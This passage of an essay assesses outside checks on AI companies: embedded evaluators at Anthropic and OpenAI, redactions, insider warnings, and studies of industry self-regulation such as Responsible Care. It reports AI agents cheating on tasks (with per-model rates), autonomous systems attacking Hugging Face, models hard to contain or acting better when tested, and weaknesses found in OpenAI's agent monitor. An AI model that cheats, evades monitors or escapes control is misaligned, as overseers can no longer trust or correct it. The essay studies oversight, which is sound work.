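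Amodei promised in September 2026 to give evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and a month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in sensitive categories the two agreed on beforehand, and Anthropic decides whether a particular fact belongs in one.

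METR had less freedom in earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's reasoning about misaligned models using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic supplied, plus ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final wording.

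Even on such terms, METR (2026) was willing to criticise Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its review in May found that Anthropic's evidence did not support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field since its release. Anthropic was expected to revise its report in response. By the time of the review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months, so a worse finding would have come too late to stop its release.

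METR had much better access in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, hiring and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear right answers. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

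METR's access also let the public compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version was accurate as a best guess, but it left out most of Anthropic's doubt about whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. METR published this five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. That may have hastened the decision, though the company had already warned investors that it might be close.

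### What METR could not show

Because Anthropic redacted the report heavily, readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can be more cautious, rather than mistaking an edited report for the whole story.

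Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial as well as safety grounds. Anthropic could still have let a second evaluator see the same evidence and report whether it agreed with METR, without revealing more to rivals.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and it had not reached a conclusion. Outsiders badly need this kind of information. For example, an evaluator with the right records could have discovered within months that OpenAI was not giving its superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

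METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, it worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to use the models. That approach was reasonable for a study of how fast research was going, but it provides little evidence of how the models behave.

### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment for the autumn assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but it still risked losing access if it reported bad news. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged this risk, saying that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models can study only a handful of companies, and has little to publish if they shut it out.

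In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One member of METR's autumn team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR rightly disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work, but such conflicts are bound to recur in a field this small.

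A company's friends can still be good critics, as METR's May review shows, but they may be so used to its way of thinking that they miss its mistakes. Gujarat's reform stopped factories from hiring or dropping their auditors, but it did not require the auditors to be strangers to the factories.

Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. The autumn team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, at a company with thousands of employees. That is enough for one careful study but not for monitoring the whole company day to day.

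Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Both work inside the organizations they examine, but bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change. A bank also can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR. The company is aware of this gap and plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

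Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but since late 2025 it has had a business group that helps large companies use Claude, so it earns more when those companies trust Claude.

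### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made the same promise of employee-like access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

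Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December studying whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar faults. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

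Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

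METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mostly help OpenAI's researchers debug their training. That work may be useful, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than assessment. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

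Critics have focused on who the assessors can talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

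The rule about unapproved employees is the worst of these restrictions. Some control over confidential conversations is reasonable, but employees are unlikely to complain about management if management hears about it first. Apollo will probably learn a great deal about OpenAI's models this way but less about its managers.

None of the four had published findings from these pilots by early December, since most of the work had barely started. But in an earlier three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, METR found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal AI agents, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Trying to break a safeguard is the most direct way to learn whether it works, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders do it.

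Google has taken part in one such exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators since.

### Which of Gujarat's reforms the companies have copied

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat after | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
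|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The factory | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | No fee, but free use of models | No fee, but free computing |
| Does anyone repeat the checks? | No | Yes, on a random sample | No announced arrangement | No announced arrangement |
| Who acts on a bad finding? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI, or its foundation's safety committee |

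The AI companies have come closest to Gujarat's reform on payment, but they still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the reform. Random assignment would be hard with so few qualified evaluators, but a government or an industry fund could choose among them and guarantee that an evaluator dropped by one company would get work at another. Repeat checks would be easier to arrange. Two evaluators could analyse the same records separately, or a second could redo a random part of the first one's work.

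OpenAI's arrangement is better than Anthropic's in one respect. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the foundation's safety and security committee, and can take disputes about access there. The committee can halt a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do by themselves. It is the closest equivalent in either arrangement to Gujarat's regulator, although it belongs to the organisation it oversees.

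### Cheating rates by model

Outside evaluators can test the products a company sells without the company's help. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks. Gray Swan tested the models in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
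| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic's model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's, though it would have cheated least if a reputation for safety closely predicted behaviour. The gap is smaller than it sounds and could come from a single kind of task, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Grok scored 50.9%, which requires cheating in at least 13 scenarios, so its gap from either model cannot come from a single kind of task.

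A company's reputation for safety seems to have some predictive value. xAI got a D in the Future of Life Institute's index a year earlier, well below the three leaders, and its model also did badly here. But Google made both the third-best model in the table and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that a company's reputation is a poor guide to a particular product.

The test covers one fault, in situations that Gray Swan designed. It does not cover whether criminals can misuse a model, whether thieves could steal its weights, how the company's unreleased models behave, or whether its leaders would delay a launch. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. And a low cheating rate is weak evidence of a company's motives, because customers dislike agents that fake their work, so even an opportunistic company would try to fix the problem.

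Gray Swan is also connected to OpenAI, the company that did best, through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but someone without such a connection should repeat the test. Because it used public models, it is much easier for others to repeat than METR's work inside Anthropic.

### Paying departing staff to keep quiet

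Employees can see much of what companies hide from evaluators, but a company can make it expensive for them to talk. In May 2024, as Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

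Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the threat. Piper then reported on company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but he could not have been sure he would when he refused.

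Before Piper's report, outsiders might have taken the silence of OpenAI's former staff as a mildly good sign. Afterward, they had to discount years of that silence, because the former staff might have kept quiet for the money. A non-disparagement agreement is most misleading when it is secret, because outsiders don't know they should ignore the silence.

Some current and former employees did speak publicly. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop punishing staff who raised concerns about risk. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. People leave for many reasons, but this group was the best placed to judge whether OpenAI was keeping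 its safety promises.

Leike's criticism is more credible because it matches what other people said about the superalignment team's computing power. But within weeks of leaving OpenAI he joined Anthropic, which benefits when people distrust OpenAI. Kokotajlo's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he risked most of his wealth and did not join a rival. He later founded the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group.

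Anthropic had used similar agreements on a smaller scale. In July 2024 McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance deals had included promises not to criticise the company. He said these promises conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that it would not enforce them. Anthropic had not threatened to take away equity people had already earned, as far as anyone has reported, but it corrected its practice only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

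### A sincere warning can be wrong

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested. Anthropic was about two months from listing its shares, which made leaving particularly expensive for him. He said the company had not yet cut corners, so his departure is a warning about what it may do later.

Giving up equity meets Spence's condition fairly well. Someone who thought the danger was exaggerated and only wanted attention would do better to stay, collect the shares and complain afterwards. The signal is weaker if the person is already rich or has a well-paid offer elsewhere, but few people would give up a large sum to express a worry they don't have.

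But giving up equity shows how strongly a departing employee believes a warning, not whether the warning is correct. Suppose Anthropic were being careful enough, and that each year one employee in a thousand became sincerely but wrongly convinced that it was not, and quit. With 5,300 employees, about five people would resign in protest every year. Outsiders would hear from those five but not from the thousands who thought the company was fine. One costly resignation is therefore quite likely even at a responsible company. Several resignations from the same team over the same problem would be much harder to dismiss.

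Coxon's remark about cutting corners is more useful than a general warning because it describes something he could observe. It is also easier to believe because it reflects well on the company he was leaving. But it covers only what he saw, and an employee in one part of a large company may know little about the rest.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied to Coxon. He has worked on the risk of deceptive models for years and may well know more about Anthropic's safeguards than someone who has left. But an employee who defends the company usually keeps his job and his stake in it by doing so, and would probably say much the same in public even if he had private doubts. Outsiders should judge such a reply by the facts in it that they can check, and give little weight to an insider's satisfaction alone.

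### Silence with shares

Most employees say nothing in public, and outsiders can learn very little from their silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular employee is seriously worried, and that a worried employee would speak out only 2% of the time. If the employee says nothing, the outsider should lower the estimate to 29.6%. If worried employees would speak out 60% of the time, silence should lower it to about 15%.

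Anthropic's employees are probably much closer to the first case, because a public warning could reduce the value of their large shareholdings, end their careers and upset their friends. These risks can influence even staff who aren't greedy. Someone who is unsure whether the danger is real has good reason to wait for better evidence, and can keep waiting because a new model comes out every few months.

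Employees take less risk when they speak anonymously. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

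Anonymous sources give up less than Coxon did, so their sincerity is less certain, and "many" could mean a few dozen people out of thousands. Talk of models too powerful to release can also impress customers and investors. But the sources were describing the newest models, which no former employee has seen. Staff who own shares in Anthropic also have no obvious reason to spread fear about its products days after those shares began trading.

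Six days after the report, Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused Anthropic's six-week delay. He may have meant that nobody had warned of a specific incident, which would be consistent with widespread unease about the next release. The embedded evaluators could help settle how serious the problem is, since some of them will work with unreleased models. But Transluce cannot publish what it finds about OpenAI's internal-only models, the ones that worry the employees.

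## What happened when industries wrote their own rules: the measured results

Nobody can yet check AI companies' promises against a long record of what their models did, but older industries have such records. Chemical makers, power companies and ski resorts wrote voluntary rules about their environmental harm, and researchers have since compared the companies that signed up with those that did not.

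Companies choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Members may pollute less only because clean companies joined, or more because dirty companies joined to improve their image. A good study therefore has to estimate how much members would have polluted if they had stayed out.

### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in the industry's own polls most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash studied American trade associations' environmental codes and found such codes only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

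The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

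*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published by King and Lenox in 2000, was the first large test of the programme. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

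Members were dirtier than other companies to begin with. In one analysis, they also improved more slowly. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership made no significant difference, but that result relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that members had not improved faster than non-members, but were more cautious about saying that members had improved more slowly.

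The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members sped up their improvement after 1990 while members carried on at about their old pace. An association could easily have presented the total alone as a success for its programme. The study's main weakness is that it had to use the number of employees as a proxy for a plant's output. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

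Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account more thoroughly for companies' choice to join by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If local officials in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, for example, Dow has less extra work to do to meet Responsible Care's codes and is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of membership's effect.

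An early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that the self-regulation program did not reduce pollution on average, and in several analyses members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that members' total pollution was 15.9% higher.

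These are differences from comparable plants, and members' pollution was falling. In the early version, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The unfavourable result therefore depends on adjustments for factors such as federal rules that forced some plants to cut hazardous emissions regardless of what their owners had promised. The method also assumes that Dow did not apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. The assumptions were tested statistically, but the estimate varied considerably between versions. The two research teams agree that Responsible Care did not make members cut pollution faster, but the claim that it made them dirtier is less certain.

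Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations without speeding up their pollution cuts. When one chemical company had an accident, investors tended to mark down its competitors as well. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. Investors may have expected the programme to lead to fewer accidents or less regulation.

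### Why the programme may have prevented accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. Members' plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12. But the paper estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, and that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69%.

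There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. It also implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. A separate estimate implies that they would have had 6.70 accidents a year per 100 plants linked to chemical processes or to breaches of the codes. That can't be right if the main estimate is, because the main estimate gives only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside, found that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or very roughly 30%. The programme probably did prevent accidents, but the 69% figure is unreliable.

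Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme improved safety but not pollution because companies had more to gain from safety. They cite average property damage of $26 million per accident, not counting lawsuits or higher insurance premiums. But a company that legally releases a toxic chemical may pay nothing for the harm to people who live nearby. Companies had to report both accidents and toxic releases to the government, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference.

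Accidents are so expensive that companies had reason to prevent them even without a programme, but according to the paper, senior managers often neglect safety even when neglect is bad for business. Weeks before the explosion that caused the 2010 BP oil spill, 46% of the rig workers who answered a survey felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a safety report every year and face their counterparts at regional meetings. It may have worked by reminding them to pay attention to safety, which they already had a business reason to do.

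However, accidents were also cheaper to prevent than pollution. Better supervision can make a plant safer, and workers have good reason to cooperate, but a large cut in pollution often requires new equipment. Both explanations fit the results. If the first is right, self-regulation will fail whenever strangers bear the harm, but if cost explains the difference, it might still protect strangers where doing so costs little.

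### Why the wrong companies join

Responsible Care's members were dirtier than average. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a voluntary scheme tends to attract companies with worse records than those that stay out. It reverses Spence's condition, because the worse company has more to gain from the signal and pays little for it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that membership costs 12 in fees and paperwork. It brings a clean company 10 in goodwill and a dirty one 30, because the dirty company has more lawsuits and protests to fear, so only the dirty company joins. Now suppose members must pass an outside audit, which costs a clean company another 3 and forces a dirty one to spend 40 on cleaning up. Membership now costs the dirty company 52, so it leaves. The public then has more reason to trust members, and if that raises the clean company's goodwill from 10 to 20, the clean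 company will join, because its total cost is only 15.

In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes. They found that heavier polluters tended to join programmes that did not punish members for breaking the rules, but this pattern did not appear in a programme that would expel rule-breakers. With only four programmes, other differences between them could explain the result.

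Self-regulation can also encourage free riding, where a company benefits from others' efforts without contributing. A company can stay out and still enjoy the industry's better reputation, or join and do nothing.

In 2000 the trade association for American ski resorts launched Sustainable Slopes, a charter of environmental principles. *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera, 2011) says the US Forest Service had recently been considering tighter limits on skiing in national forests, where many large western resorts operate, so the industry had reason to look responsible. *Ski areas green image not backed by action* (High Country News) reports that 177 resorts belonged to the programme, which had no outside oversight, specific standards or penalties.

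*Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) compared western resorts in the programme with nearby non-members, using conservation groups' environmental scorecards, and found that members were more likely to score badly. The scorecards are the study's weakness, because they penalised expansion into undeveloped land, and a resort planning to expand would also have a strong reason to join. A follow-up after five years, by Rivera, De Leon and Chris Koerber, found that members did better at conserving natural resources but no better overall.

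### Early and late joiners

A study of American electricity companies distinguished those that acted on a voluntary climate programme from those that did little more than sign up. The industry's trade bodies and the Department of Energy agreed on the programme, Climate Challenge, in 1994, and the industry hoped it would make regulation of greenhouse gases unnecessary. Each company set its own target for 2000. The department reviewed the companies' own reports but could not punish anyone, and a company could leave at any time.

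Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, examined 132 large investor-owned utilities that produced 61% of US electricity. They measured carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity and, like the chemical studies, adjusted for which kinds of company joined. Members as a whole cut emissions no more than non-members. Companies that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 did cut them significantly more than non-members, but those that signed later did not.

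The companies that joined early had helped to negotiate the programme. They faced more political pressure over the environment in their states, were more visible, and had already invested more in controlling pollution. Late joiners had done less, and joining protected them from criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put one utility, Virginia Power, on a list of the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the government was also announcing that members had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992, so a newcomer that did nothing was unlikely to ruin the programme.

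Only 18 of the 124 agreements came after the ceremony, so the study included few late joiners. Companies under pressure that had already begun to invest might have cut emissions without any programme, so the results are better evidence of which companies join early than of how joining affects emissions.

### Programmes with outside audits

The most favourable large study concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management first published in 1996. To be certified, a site must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, check its progress, and have an outside auditor confirm that it does so. Like Responsible Care, the standard prescribes procedures but does not limit how much a company pollutes.

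In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified sites cut their emissions more, and this held after Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each site's past emissions and legal record, and for the possibility that sites already improving were the ones that sought certificates. That last adjustment is the hardest to get right and is the study's main weakness. All the sites were under legal supervision, so the result may not apply where there is none.

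Potoski and Prakash called the standard's enforcement a "weak sword". Companies pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there, and don't have to publish the findings. An auditor the company can drop may still notice that a site has no plan, and managers who expect a visit have a reason to prepare. The Gujarat audits failed to measure pollution accurately because auditors could easily write down a false number. A check that a company has a working procedure may be harder to fake, although it also proves less.

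Responsible Care later moved in the same direction. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), when Lenox publicised his findings that year, Terry Yosie, an official of the chemical association, replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes as a major change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He has an interest in believing this, but an unflattering study by outsiders could plausibly lead an association to accept inspection.

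King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so their results describe the programme before this reform. Certification makes it harder for a member to ignore the codes completely, but it does not set how much a plant should emit, which the codes had left to each company.

### What the better programmes had in common

| Programme | Who checked members? | What happened to members that did nothing? | Measured result |
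|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | The members themselves | Some pressure from other companies | No faster pollution cuts, but probably fewer accidents |
| Sustainable Slopes | No outsider | Nothing | Members scored worse at first, and no better overall after five years |
| Climate Challenge | The government, from members' own reports | Nothing | No overall difference, but early joiners cut more |
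| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | They could lose the certificate | Members cut emissions more |

Outside audits are the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and the other three programmes, and they probably helped it work. But its sites also volunteered individually, whereas Responsible Care enrolled every member of a trade association, including companies that had joined the association mainly for its lobbying. A comparison of four programmes can't separate the effect of audits from the effect of how participants joined.

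Audits were not always necessary. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without them, because companies already had a strong interest in safety. The first utilities to join Climate Challenge cut emissions without the programme threatening penalties, but state politicians and regulators were watching them. King's list of what successful programmes share includes pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules. King and Lenox thought that nuclear operators' self-regulation had worked partly because a government regulator backed it.

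Specific targets might matter too, but these studies say little about them, since none of the programmes set every member the same one.

### A few AI companies with their own promises

Much of the evidence on adverse selection comes from industries where a company could easily escape notice. Responsible Care had between 130 and 160 member companies in an industry of about 1,500, and few people outside a town with a chemical plant could have named the plant's owner. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, each of which publishes a safety framework. Journalists and researchers compare these frameworks in detail, so a company with poor safeguards is less likely to go unnoticed among competitors with good ones.

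The available rankings do not show adverse selection among the first companies to publish frameworks either. Those three companies got better grades in the Future of Life Institute's index than the companies that followed, though the index partly rewards disclosure. A company's poor practices are easier to miss when it signs a joint pledge, such as the White House commitments, which had sixteen signatories.

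Companies in a small industry also have more reason to protect its reputation. Suppose the loss of trust after a disaster would cost the industry $100 million, and a safeguard that prevents the disaster costs $10 million. A company with a quarter of the market would lose $25 million, so it will pay for the safeguard even if nobody else contributes. A company with a thousandth of the market would lose only $100,000 and will leave the safeguard to others. King and Lenox similarly argued that DuPont was so large that it could gain from improving its industry's image even while smaller companies did nothing. But this incentive applies only to disasters that would damage trust in AI companies. Even the largest company would lose little if nobody could trace the harm to a model.

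The findings about weak checks don't depend on the size of the industry, because a company that sets its own targets and judges its own performance can neglect those targets whether it has five competitors or 1,500. AI safety frameworks look much like Responsible Care's codes in that they mostly describe what a company will do and let the company decide whether it has done enough.

The contrast between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI too. Customers already punish a company whose AI agent deletes their files, so a voluntary programme that draws managers' attention to such failures may be enough. Voluntary rules need outside enforcement most when strangers would be the victims, as with biological weapons, unless the safeguard is cheap.

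The utility study suggests looking at when a company made its promise and what pressure it was under. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks well before the deadline agreed in Seoul, while Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI waited until the deadline. If AI companies behave like electricity companies, the later group is more likely to have written a policy without changing much else. The early group earns only limited credit from this comparison, because by the spring of 2025 all three had added exceptions that depend on what their competitors do.

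Researchers may never be able to test AI companies as King and Lenox tested chemical makers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Even if three of six AI companies joined and all three turned out safer than the other three, this would prove little, because chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. Researchers could learn more by counting incidents within each company before and after it adopts a particular safeguard, but the company would have to record incidents consistently and let outsiders see the records.

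## Industries where self-regulation gave way under competition

Chemical makers wrote their voluntary codes to repair a damaged reputation. Investors, governments and passengers, by contrast, relied every day on credit ratings, car inspections, bank supervision and aircraft certification. In all four, firms competing for business, or people who depended on those firms, did part of the checking.

Competition is easy to blame after a failure because nearly every company has competitors. Researchers have measured its effect on credit ratings and car inspections by comparing markets with more and less competition. The evidence on investment banks and Boeing comes mostly from official inquiries, which can establish who knew what and when, but not what would have happened with fewer rivals.

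### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors once paid for ratings. In the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it hard to stop them sharing, the agencies began to charge the companies that issue bonds instead, according to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

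A company that issues bonds may care much more about the rating than about the rating agency's fee. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, or $212,500 on a bond of $500 million. If a rating one step lower raised the interest rate by just 0.1 percentage points, the company would pay an extra $500,000 every year. It would gladly pay double the fee for the higher rating, so a strict agency risks losing the customer. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Investors who already own the bond don't want a downgrade either.

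The main safeguard was the agencies' concern for their reputations. If investors stopped trusting an agency, issuers would have no reason to pay for its opinion. Moody's and S&P dominated the market for decades, so each could expect many more years of fees if it stayed honest, much like the firm in Klein and Leffler's model that has a premium to protect. They also rated nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay.

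Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew into a serious alternative to Moody's and S&P through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. Its share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its ratings also began to matter more in July 2005. Until then, Lehman Brothers' widely used bond index had classed a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did. Afterward, the index used the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so an investment-grade rating from Fitch could keep a bond from being classed as junk when Moody's and S&P disagreed.

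Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch's share grew more. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, or one in nine after adjustment for each company's accounts and for lasting differences between companies. The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

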